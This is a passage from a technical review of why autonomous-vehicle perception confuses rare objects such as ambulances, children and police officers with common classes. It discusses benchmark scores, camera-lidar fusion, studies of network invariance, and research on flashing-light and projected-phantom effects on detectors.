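Most other public datasets have coarser lists of classes. Ding and colleagues list eight in KITTI, the 2012 German dataset that started this line of research: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. BDD100K, a large American video dataset, has ten, including traffic signs and traffic lights. Neither list has a class for emergency vehicles or children. According to Fong and colleagues, researchers using KITTI mostly compare results for cars alone because the leaderboard has no overall score.

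*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) studies rare classes using nuScenes and Argoverse 2. It excludes KITTI and Waymo's public dataset because, by the paper's count, both label only three common classes. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) designed *Argoverse 2* to include enough rare objects for training and testing. It has 30 categories, 26 of which have at least 6,000 boxes each.

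### Scoring detectors on eighteen classes

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to test how well detectors find the classes that the nuScenes task merges or drops. Ma and colleagues extended the work and have since added detectors published as late as 2026. They retrained more than a dozen detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, which group police vehicles and ambulances as "emergency vehicle" and include separate classes for children and police officers.

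The classes are sorted into three groups by number of labelled boxes: many (over 50,000), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and few (under 5,000). The last group consists of emergency vehicles, children, police officers, strollers, debris and personal mobility devices such as scooters.

Their main score is average precision (AP), calculated separately for each class. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its centre lies within a set distance of the centre of a labelled object. When the confidence threshold is lowered, the detector finds more of the objects (higher recall) but also produces more false alarms (lower precision). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A low AP can therefore mean that the detector missed objects, put them in the wrong place or gave them the wrong label.

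One widely used lidar detector, CenterPoint, averages 64.8 on the ten official classes but 39.2 on the eighteen. Its average is 76.4 for the common group, 43.1 for the middle group and 3.5 for the rare group. Detectors that also use cameras do little better on rare classes, with one type of exception, as these AP scores from Ma and colleagues show:

| Class | BEVFormer (cameras only) | DeepInteraction (cameras and lidar) | CMT (cameras and lidar) | CenterPoint and Co-DINO (separately trained, then combined) |
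|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Child | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 1.1 | 30.9 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 0.9 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Construction worker | 21.5 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Car | 60.8 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Adult | 50.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 89.2 |

The detectors in the last two columns score almost the same on cars, but one scores four times as high as the other on emergency vehicles. A developer who looked only at the car scores would have no reason to prefer either.

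Small differences between the rare-class scores are not reliable. The scores come from the validation set, which holds 6,019 of the 40,157 labelled frames in nuScenes. If emergency vehicles are spread evenly across the frames, the validation set has only about 100 boxes for them, possibly from as few as three vehicles. A single police car could account for the gap between 1.5 and 6.9, but the gap between 28.0 and 88.5 is harder to explain by the small sample, especially as the other rare classes also score low.

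### What the detectors call an ambulance

AP alone does not show whether a detector missed the ambulances or mislabelled them. To find out, Ma and colleagues built a confusion matrix, a table of the labels the detector gives each kind of object. For each labelled object, they counted the labels of all detections within 2 metres of its centre. They did this separately for vehicles, pedestrians and movable objects, using CenterPoint combined with a camera detector.

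In each family, the detector most often misclassified rare classes as the most common one. It misclassified emergency vehicles, trucks and construction vehicles as cars, and rarer pedestrian classes as adults.

Because of the 2-metre radius, the result is more reliable for vehicles than for people. Two vehicles whose centres are 2 metres apart would be touching or nearly touching, so a "car" label that close to an ambulance's centre almost certainly refers to the ambulance. But a child often walks within 2 metres of a parent, and a correct "adult" box on the parent could count as a mistake about the child. Ma and colleagues note that adults are often close to children and strollers, and they suspect that closeness also explains why bicycles are sometimes detected as cars.

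A different experiment shows that the network's design caused part of the problem. The original CenterPoint splits its classes among several output branches by size and shape. In the first 18-class version, emergency vehicles shared a branch with debris, strollers, mobility devices and pushable objects. When boxes of different classes in the same branch overlapped, the software kept only the most confident one, which favoured the common classes.

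With this design, the AP for emergency vehicles was 0.1. Ma and colleagues then gave all the classes one shared branch and let a box suppress only overlapping boxes of its own class. The AP rose to 10.3 with the same lidar and the same training examples. The lidar data therefore contained some evidence of the difference, which the first design did not use. For children the AP stayed at 0.1, so the first design does not explain that class's low score.

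### Why lidar merges these classes and a camera can separate them

Lidar captures an object's size and shape but not its colour or lettering. The lidar on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, about 1.3 degrees apart. At 30 metres, neighbouring beams are about 0.7 metres apart in height, so a light bar 15 centimetres tall can fall between them. A police car then produces nearly the same points as a civilian car of the same model, which for a lidar-only system is close to aliasing at the sensor.

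Ma and colleagues observe that even people struggle to find strollers in lidar points. But lidar detectors do find most objects. CenterPoint's average recall is 85.5 per cent for vehicles and 95.5 per cent for pedestrians when any label within the right family counts as correct. It usually draws a box in about the right place and labels it as the most common object with that shape.

Unlike lidar detectors, camera detectors can recognise paint, uniforms and lamps, but they judge distance poorly from a single image. Peri and colleagues first combined the two by keeping a lidar detection only if a camera detection lay within a set distance of it. This filtering raised CenterPoint's average for the rare group from 4.3 to 9.4. It removes false alarms but cannot correct a wrong label, such as an emergency vehicle labelled "car".

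Ma and colleagues' later method lets the camera change the label. It trains a lidar detector and an ordinary two-dimensional image detector separately, and combines their outputs in these steps:

1. Project each lidar box onto the camera image and pair it with a camera box that overlaps it enough.
2. Discard camera boxes without a lidar partner, and multiply the confidence of unpaired lidar boxes by 0.4.
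3. If the two labels in a pair differ, keep the lidar's position and size but take the camera's label and confidence.
4. If the labels agree, combine the two confidence scores.

For the last step, they assume that the two detectors' errors are independent once the true class is known. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c),

where c is the class and p(c) is its prior probability. Each detector's score already reflects how rare the class is, so multiplying the two scores would count the rarity twice. Dividing by p(c) removes one of the two. Suppose that "car" and "emergency vehicle" are the only classes, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the camera gives an emergency vehicle a probability of 0.6 and the lidar 0.3. Multiplying without the division yields 39 per cent. With the division, the result is 85 per cent. In practice Ma and colleagues do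 not take p(c) from the class counts. They adjust it for each class to get the best AP on the validation set, and since they also report their scores on that set, the results may be slightly flattering.

With the image detector Co-DINO, the method reaches an average of 29.2 for the rare group, compared with 4.3 for the same lidar detector alone. CLOCs, an older fusion method, reaches 15.1 with the same pair of detectors. It combines only detections that agree on the class, so it cannot correct a label. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the idea that the camera helps mainly by relabelling objects the lidar has already found.

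A test with perfect camera boxes supports this more directly. Ma and colleagues replaced the image detector's output with the annotators' true boxes and labels, and left the lidar detector unchanged. The average for the rare group rose to 73.6, not far below the common group's 85.9. Most rare objects therefore already had a usable lidar box. The true boxes also show which lidar boxes are false alarms, so better labels don't account for all of the gain. The remaining 26 points were lost on objects that the lidar detector missed or placed badly, errors that camera labels can't fix under this method.

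Cropping each lidar detection out of the image and having a separate classifier label it gave an average of 34.0 over all classes, 5.2 points below CenterPoint alone. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the crop removes the surroundings, which help identify an object.

### Where the camera also fails

Even the combined detector has an AP of only 32.1 for children. Ma and colleagues attribute this to perspective. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a 1.2-metre child 10 metres away appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 15 metres away. Body proportions and the point where the feet touch the ground can still distinguish them, but these are hard to make out when a person is only a few dozen pixels tall.

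Lidar could help here because it measures distance and so reveals the real height. But the combined method takes its label from the camera whenever the two detectors disagree. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose final stage uses image and lidar features together. In one example, this detector correctly labels a child that a lidar-only model labels as an adult. Over the whole validation set, though, its AP for children is 29.8, no better than that of the simpler method. Using both image and lidar features did not solve the problem, so perspective is probably not the only cause.

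Police officers are harder still, with an AP of 16.1. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the lidar detector labelled an officer "adult" and the camera detector labelled the same person "construction worker". The method used the camera's label, so its final answer was also wrong.

Distance matters even more for emergency vehicles. The combined detector's AP for them is 43.1 within 30 metres and 0.2 beyond that. A lidar box at the longer range may contain very few points, and the method discards any camera box without a matching lidar box, so it can lose an ambulance that the camera detector recognised. CMT, which does not have this rule, has an AP of 4.5 at long range.

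An ambulance driving 30 kilometres per hour faster than the car ahead closes the last 30 metres in 3.6 seconds. The benchmark only scores detections of vehicles within 50 metres, while California's rule on yielding to emergency vehicles refers to a red lamp visible from 1,000 feet (305 metres). A detector could therefore get a perfect score and still recognise an ambulance later than an attentive driver would.

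### Does more data separate the classes?

CenterPoint's average for rare classes is 3.5 on nuScenes and 30.2 on Argoverse 2. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled. The datasets have different classes and different objects in their rare groups, and the training combined ten lidar scans for nuScenes and five for Argoverse 2.

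"Rare" also means something different in each dataset. In nuScenes, the rare classes have fewer than 5,000 boxes, while 26 Argoverse 2 categories have at least 6,000. If those are the 26 classes that Ma and colleagues tested, they would all be in the middle or common group by the nuScenes limits. CenterPoint averages 43.1 on the middle group in nuScenes, so 30.2 is not surprising.

A controlled test would take one dataset, remove examples of a class step by step and retrain the detector each time. The next best evidence is the spread of scores within nuScenes, where the sensors and the training are the same for every class. Across the three groups, more boxes go with higher scores. Within the rare group, the pattern disappears. These are the box counts from the data card and the combined detector's AP scores:

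| Class | Boxes in nuScenes | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 42.3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 687 | 28.0 |
| Police officer | 727 | 16.1 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 45.4 |
| Child | 2,066 | 32.1 |
| Debris | 3,016 | 11.4 |

The class with the most boxes has the lowest score, and the class with the fewest has the second highest. A stroller doesn't look much like anything else on the road, but a police officer looks like an adult in dark clothes, and debris can look like almost anything. The middle group has similar contrasts. Motorcycles have 12,617 boxes and an AP of 80.7, while construction vehicles have more boxes (14,671) but an AP of only 40.0. A class's score depends on how closely it resembles a more common class as well as on its number of examples.

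Better fusion networks trained on the same data have not closed the gap between common and rare classes. *CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-and-lidar detector designed to carry over to unfamiliar conditions. When Ma and colleagues retrained it on the 18 classes, it averaged 79.8 on the common group and 9.2 on the rare one. Networks like CCF learn from camera and lidar data recorded together and labelled with three-dimensional boxes, which are expensive to draw.

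A separate image detector can learn from any labelled photograph. When Ma and colleagues added training images from outside nuScenes, the average for the rare group rose from 16.9 to 23.5, while the average for the common group rose by only one point. Making the two detectors' confidence scores comparable then raised the rare group's average to 27.1, and the formula for combining the scores raised it to 29.2.

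FOMO-3D draws on a much larger source through its image model, OWLv2, which was trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs from the internet and can look for any object a user names. FOMO-3D averages 27.6 on the rare group. To test where the gain came from, Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, which has about the same mix of classes as nuScenes. The rare-group average fell to 12.2, close to the 10.6 of their lidar-only version, while the common-group average hardly changed. OWLv2 is also larger and has a different design, which may explain some of the difference.

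Both results are consistent with the theory that common examples alone cannot separate merged situations. Detection improved with data that identified the rare objects or helped the network learn features it could reuse for them. In the FOMO-3D test, adding more driving images with the usual mix of classes improved detection little.

Web data can also introduce new confusions between classes. Yang and colleagues warn that OWLv2 may confuse classes that internet captions describe in similar terms, such as truck and trailer. They call this an information bottleneck, because a detector that relies on OWLv2's features may lose a difference that was visible in the image. Captions for photographs of ambulances seldom need to mention whether the lights were on, so OWLv2 may also capture this distinction poorly, though Yang and colleagues did not test it.

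### When a near miss is not near

Peri and colleagues argued that calling a child an adult is better than not detecting the child at all, and designed a metric that reflects this. nuScenes arranges its classes in a tree, with "object" at the top, families such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian" below, and individual classes at the bottom. In the standard AP for "child", every "child" box that is not on a child counts as a false alarm. At the new metric's first level, "child" boxes on other kinds of pedestrian no longer count as false alarms. At the second level, "child" boxes on any other labelled object don't count either.

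Comparing the levels shows which confusions lower the score. For the combined detector, the AP for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7 at the first level and then only to 44.9, so almost all of the excused false alarms are "child" labels on other people. For construction workers, the scores are 63.9, 73.5 and 76.5. The lidar detector alone scores 0.1 for children at every level because it almost never labels a child correctly, so excusing its false alarms on adults doesn't raise the score.

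The metric gives partial credit by not penalising false alarms, but it never counts a mislabelled object as found. If a detector calls every child an adult, only its score for adults benefits. Its score for children is still zero, which is the right result for a car that has to slow down for children.

The metric's weakness is that it measures how close an error is by distance in the tree, where a car is as close to an ambulance as it is to a truck. This is reasonable for avoiding collisions, since a correctly placed box labelled "car" is enough to stop the vehicle from driving into a parked ambulance. But the same label is a serious error if the ambulance is coming up from behind with its siren on, because the planner then lacks the information it needs to make way. It can also be dangerous when an ambulance is about to cross a junction against a red light, because the software may predict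 that it will stop, as an ordinary car would.

A better measure of closeness would be the added loss from acting on the wrong label, which depends on the situation as well as the class. nuScenes has had a metric of this kind, planning KL-divergence, since 2020. As Fong and colleagues describe it, the metric compares what a planner would do given the detector's output with what it would do given the human labels. A score of zero means that the detector's errors made no difference to the plan.

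This comparison is of little use for emergency vehicles, however. The official task removes them from the human labels, so a planner that uses those labels has no ambulance to yield to. The metric would also need a planner that can yield to emergency vehicles.

### From benchmarks to cars on the road

None of these scores comes from a car in commercial service. Companies train on private recordings, which can contain far more emergency vehicles than nuScenes, and some of their cars have microphones and longer-range sensors. Their software can also follow a vehicle over many seconds and use its behaviour as evidence. Ma and colleagues point out that safety depends on tracking, prediction and planning as well as detection.

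The best research detectors would also be hard to use in a car as they stand. The combined method takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 5 metres. FOMO-3D does not run in real time, and Yang and colleagues recommend it for labelling recordings after the drive. This could still help developers search their recordings for rare objects, since it does not rely on the labels the car's own software assigned.

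There is little public evidence about which labels companies use. Yang and colleagues at Waabi, a Canadian self-driving company, tested FOMO-3D on nuScenes and on Waabi's own highway recordings. For the highway recordings they used five classes: vehicle, towed object, cone, person and cyclist. Police cars and ambulances had no separate class. This was a research experiment, and Waabi's trucks may well use a longer list on the road.

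## Laboratory experiments: networks that ignore differences, flashing lights and pictures of objects

Benchmark scores show that detectors confuse ambulances with cars, but the ambulances in a set of recordings differ from the cars in many ways, so the cause is hard to isolate. In a laboratory, researchers can switch on a lamp and change nothing else. They can also take a network's output for one image and search for other images that produce the same output.

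### Different images, one description

Working backwards is easiest with an invertible network, which can reconstruct its input exactly from its final numbers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The network turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, and only 1,000 of them, one per category, determined the label. The team combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first.

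The network was about as accurate as others of its time, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 24.7 to 30.4 per cent for three standard networks. The team also found the fault in ResNet152, a standard network that cannot run in reverse, but its outputs matched only approximately.

In the invertible network, the full list of numbers still contained the whole image. The difference was lost only at the last step, because the classifier used 1,000 of the numbers and ignored the rest. A planner that receives a detector's labels but not its features can similarly miss differences that the features may still contain.

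Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Let z_s be the numbers that determine the label, z_n the remaining numbers and y the correct label. The information that an image x carries about y then splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training increases the first part. Once z_s predicts the training labels well, the loss no longer pushes the network to move more evidence out of z_n. If body shape alone identifies nearly every car, for example, evidence from paint and lamps can stay among the ignored numbers. To fix this, the team trains a second classifier to predict the label from z_n and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. The method needs the correct label for every example, so it cannot restore a distinction the labels omit.

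A toy task suggests that more data of the same kind would not have helped. A network learned to tell apart points on two nested spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, with 100 per cent accuracy, but the team could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this fault.

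Some methods for making networks more reliable also make them ignore important differences. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly to matter to a person, but enough to change the label a network gives it. The usual defence trains the network to keep its label under any change up to a set size, but a change of that size can also alter what the image shows. Jacobsen (2019) warned of this side effect in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using human judges and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

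Their most striking case is a network proven to keep the correct label for 87 per cent of the test images when the brightness of every pixel changes by any amount up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits within this limit. The network kept the original label for 96 of them, but its labels matched those of the human judges for only 63. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its labels matched the judges' 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it also covered images that no longer showed the original digit.

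On the automatically altered digits that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched their labels 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for one of the defended networks. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because no other image task then had networks with this kind of robustness, but their argument applies wherever a small part of the image matters, including in traffic. A camera with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree field of view shows a 15-centimetre lamp at 50 metres as a patch about four pixels across. A network that has learned to ignore every change of that size will also ignore whether the lamp is lit.

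### Model metamers

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a given system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. About 20 people per experiment then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

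Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original images. People recognized metamers from the latest stages at rates close to guessing for all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on restyled images that make texture a less useful clue. Feather and colleagues point out that in a network that only passes information forward, later stages cannot recover a difference between two inputs that an earlier stage represents identically.

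Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. This seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues checked the final label after a limited change to the image, while Feather and colleagues matched internal features and set no limit on the change. A network can have features closer to human perception and still give the same label to a 3 and to a 5 made by altering that 3.

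Each network also ignores some differences that other networks detect. Metamers that people could not recognise were usually hard for other networks to recognise too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes images matched to several networks at once, which can look natural even when they come from late stages. The differences between networks support using two different detectors, such as the lidar and camera pair in the benchmark tests, because the second may distinguish two scenes that the first treats as the same.

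Metamers look like noise partly because of how researchers search for them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a search method that finds images farther from the original than metamers are. When the images are made for the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognise them far more often than they recognise metamers. Metamers therefore prove that a network treats some very different images as the same, but they are a poor guide to what such images typically look like. A car's camera will never record such carefully tuned noise, so pairs of ordinary photographs are a more relevant test.

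### Newer models and ordinary photographs

Many systems that combine images and text use an image network like CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions. Researchers have collected "CLIP-blind pairs", which *VisualScratchpad* (2026) defines as pairs of images that CLIP represents as very similar but DINO, a network trained only on images, represents as different. Since DINO separates them, the difference is present in the pixels, but CLIP's features reflect it only weakly.

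The images in each pair differ in ways such as orientation, colour, number or the state of an object, and a lit lamp makes the same kind of difference. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports an average score of 12.6 per cent for one CLIP model on a benchmark of such pairs. Training that moved the model's features closer to those of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, raised the score to 15.6 per cent. Researchers chose the pairs because they were hard, so these scores do not measure how often CLIP merges ordinary photographs.

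*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for such blind spots. The gradient of CLIP's loss with respect to an image's features is a weighted sum of caption embeddings. Training therefore controls how the features respond to image changes only along the directions that captions cover. This would explain why the features can lose details that captions seldom mention, such as an ambulance's lit lamps. DINO's training leaves gaps in the directions that its learned image groupings don't cover.

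Even when a network has no blind spot, the overall similarity of its features can be a poor guide to what matters in a scene. In *Same Space or Not* (2026), each question has four images, one of which contradicts the layout shown in the other three. People found that image 97 per cent of the time. Picking the image whose features were least similar to the rest succeeded only 17 to 22 per cent of the time across 17 image networks, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An unusual camera angle probably changes the features more than a misplaced object does. The features may still contain enough information to find the contradiction, since the test used only one crude measure of similarity.

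Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used small classifiers to find where six openly available vision-language models lose a difference. Zhang blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how far the probabilities of the next word moved:

VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_blurred, q) ).

Here f gives the probabilities for image x and question q. A VSI of zero means the blur made no difference. On three perception benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of the examples scored below 0.05, depending on the model and benchmark.

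Zhang then took 83 examples on which one of the models had shown almost no reaction. A simple classifier using each model's image features could tell blurred images from sharp ones 72 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet the most probable first word of the answer changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases, so the language half of the model mostly did not use the difference present in the image features.

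The experiment exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Zhang selected the 83 examples for their lack of reaction, and blurring part of an image does not always change the right answer. None of the models was driving software, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. But the result matters for cars that use a language model to interpret unusual scenes, because a model can extract good image features and still give an output that does not reflect them. Even highly confident answers did not always reflect those features. In some examples, three of the models gave the same wrong answer with over 99 per cent confidence, and blurring the relevant region hardly affected it.

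The models also tended to ignore the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs. A second model may therefore add less protection than the metamer experiments suggest, especially if both models learned from image captions.

Poor images make a network more likely to merge different situations. *Mint* (2025) found that CLIP's features for different images become more alike as the images get more corrupted, and that accuracy falls as the classes move closer together. At night, an emergency vehicle's lights can degrade the image.

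### Emergency lights that hide the car beneath them

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how flashing lights affect object detectors, prompted by Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The researchers fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights and filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the rest. Four open-source detectors processed every frame. With the lights off, their confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it swung widely and at times fell below 0.4 in three detectors whose results the paper shows together. One of them, SSD, gave the car a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

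The lit half came second in every recording, so something other than the light could have changed between the halves. A frequency test makes that unlikely. The team filmed a blue light with a dashboard camera and found that the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, but only while the light was on. A separate light sensor measured the same frequency in the lamp's light.

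The effect appeared with seven driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone, but its size varied with the light and the conditions. The team tested 14 flashing patterns, seven from a blue light and seven from a red and blue one. With the blue light, the detector Faster R-CNN found the car with at least 0.9 confidence in about 90 per cent of frames. With the red and blue light, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20 per cent of frames. In a series filmed from daylight into night, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence with the lights on fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in the dark.

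Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none made up for the lost detections. A tracker should be able to bridge a short gap by linking the detections before and after it, but ten missed frames in a row are harder to bridge than ten scattered ones. The share of missed frames alone therefore does not show how dangerous the misses are.

### Why the flashing fault is different from aliasing

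In these recordings, switching on the lights, which should mark the car as special, lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present. In the worst frames, a system with an ordinary confidence threshold would miss the car. This is different from merging the lit and unlit car, which would leave the detector's output unchanged when the lights came on.

Aliasing also occurred in the frames where the detectors found the car. They were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a label for cars but none for police cars, so the best they could output for the Civic was "car", whether its lights were on or off. Fixing the missed detections would give a planner a steady box to avoid, but no indication that the car ahead might be an emergency vehicle at work.

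Software that stored the confidence score over time could recognise a flashing light by its rhythm, because the score rises and falls 1.3 times a second instead of staying steady. Keeping only the detections above a threshold discards most of this information.

Feldman and colleagues' remedy, Caracetamol, cleans each frame with a network that removes the glare, then passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes. The original detector also processes the untouched frame, and a final step combines the two sets of detections. The team tested the components on real footage of emergency vehicles from YouTube. These are the results for the original detectors and for the retrained copies working on cleaned frames:

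| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share of detections above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% |

For YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, average confidence rose by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33. The gain for SSD was much smaller. These measures cover only confidence in detected cars, so they do not show whether the retrained detectors also report cars where there are none.

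The source of the gain differed between detectors. Retraining alone raised the average for Faster R-CNN from 0.63 to 0.80, and cleaning the frames added only 0.01. YOLOv3 needed both, since retraining alone reached 0.54 and cleaning alone 0.48. General-purpose glare removal did little for either detector, although it can make images look better to people. The best of four existing methods left Faster R-CNN at 0.59, slightly below its score on untouched frames.

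Removing the glare also makes a frame of a police car on a call look more like one of a parked patrol car. If later stages received only cleaned frames, this fix for missed detections could create aliasing. Caracetamol keeps the original frame, but uses it only to preserve the original detector's detections. Feldman and colleagues write on the project's website that an earlier version of the study, which called the effect EpileptiCar, included a classifier for flashing lights. If the planner received the output of such a classifier, it could distinguish the two situations.

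The study used real driver-assistance cameras but not the detection software that carmakers pair with them. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System* notes that the researchers aren't sure whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested. Some cars also have radar, which glare does not affect. The researchers say on the project's website that they do not know whether the effect caused the Tesla crashes.

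### Pictures and projections taken for real objects

A single camera image cannot give the distance of an object of unknown size, so a nearby child can look as tall as a distant adult. A person 1.8 metres tall at 20 metres covers the same part of the image as a 0.9-metre picture of that person at 10 metres. If nothing else in the frame differs, this is aliasing at the sensor, and no software can resolve it from that frame. *Ghost Attack* (2026) calls this flaw "depth-collapsed" sensing and argues that sharper sensors are more exposed to high-quality fakes. The geometry supports only the weaker claim that extra pixels do not add depth, and they may even reveal the grain of a print.

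A moving car can tell the picture from the person by comparing frames. Suppose it drives towards both at 10 metres per second. Half a second later, the picture is 5 metres away and appears twice as tall, while the person is 15 metres away and appears only a third taller. If the car knows its own speed, it can work out both distances from the two frames. With a second camera or a lidar, it can measure them without waiting for another frame.

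A life-size picture on a wall is harder to distinguish from a real person, because it grows in the image as the car approaches, just as a person at that distance would. The two still differ in shape. A lidar detects only the flat wall, or the bare road if the figure is projected onto it, whereas a real person stands out from the background. If a life-size cardboard figure is standing in the lane, the lidar correctly detects an obstacle, and the car should stop whether or not it is a person.

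*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020) examines driver-assistance systems that react to projected images as if they were real objects. The later conference version (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues) reports that a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, an add-on warning system, both treated an image that appeared for only milliseconds as a real object. Printed pictures can also fool detectors. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a detector labelling the people on a billboard as pedestrians, and *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that several detectors labelled flat pictures on a road surface as vehicles.

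Nassi told ITS International, "This is not a bug" (Spencer, 2020, *'Phantom' menace endangers AV passengers, says study*). The detector is meant to find things that look like people or signs, and a good picture does look like one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) likewise classifies false projections as a misuse of what the model is meant to do.

Yet a real camera frame usually contains more than the figure, such as the edge of the billboard, the texture of the wall or light that falls the wrong way for a solid body. A detector that ignores these clues represents the situations as the same, even though the sensor readings differ. In *PHANTOM*, one detector's response depended mainly on the wheels and rear edges in the picture, which suggests that convincing local details were enough. Tests in *bAdvertisement* showed that the Mobileye 630 PRO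 ignored a sign's colour and surroundings.

The model in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) uses an object's context, surface and reflected light to distinguish phantoms from real objects. Its AUC is 0.99, which means that, given one random phantom and one random real object, it would correctly pick out the phantom 99 per cent of the time. This figure is for the researchers' own image collection and may be lower on unfamiliar streets.

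In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025), Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld found a similar gap between the information in a model's features and how the model normally uses it. They collected about 1,200 images of real objects and of toys, statues, drawings and other look-alikes in 16 categories, including cars and bicycles. CLIP compared each image with two descriptions, one of a real object and one of something that resembles it. It was right 58 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on how the descriptions were worded.

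The researchers then averaged the difference between look-alike and real images in CLIP's features, leaving out the category under test. Adding this average difference to a description's features raised the best accuracy to about 95 per cent. CLIP's features therefore already held most of the distinction, and it carried over to categories left out of the average. The researchers compared many wordings and thresholds and reported the best result, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

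### When the object is real and its role is not

In 2021, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at about 80 miles per hour followed a truck that was carrying traffic lights. The car's screen, shown in Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*, displayed a constant stream of signals flying out of the back of the truck. Depth measurements from a lidar would not have helped, because the traffic lights were real, solid objects.

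The lights' movement distinguished them from signals that control a junction, which stay in place. The stream of lights on the screen suggests that the software treated each detection as a fixed signal, let it drift past the car and then detected the same lights again. If so, its description of the scene could not represent a traffic light as cargo. The car did not brake, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, and the report's copy in the AI Incident Database adds that the lights were deactivated. The mistake may have had no consequence because an unlit signal does not tell a car to stop.

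Telangana Today's *Tesla’s self-driving autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow light* (2021) reports that another Tesla repeatedly displayed a low yellow moon as an amber traffic light and kept slowing down. Unlike a real signal, the moon does not grow or shift in the image as the car moves forward. A map of junctions would also have shown that there was no signal there. Both incidents come from drivers' videos without the vehicles' logs, so the explanations are inferred from what the screens displayed.

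### From a staged failure to a rate on the road

Staged tests are strong evidence of cause because the researcher controls the difference. When detection falters in time with a lamp, the lamp is almost certainly responsible. But the number of failures on the road also depends on how often cars meet such a scene and on what the rest of the system does. For one kind of scene,

harmful failures per mile = encounters per mile × P(failure | encounter) × P(harm | failure).

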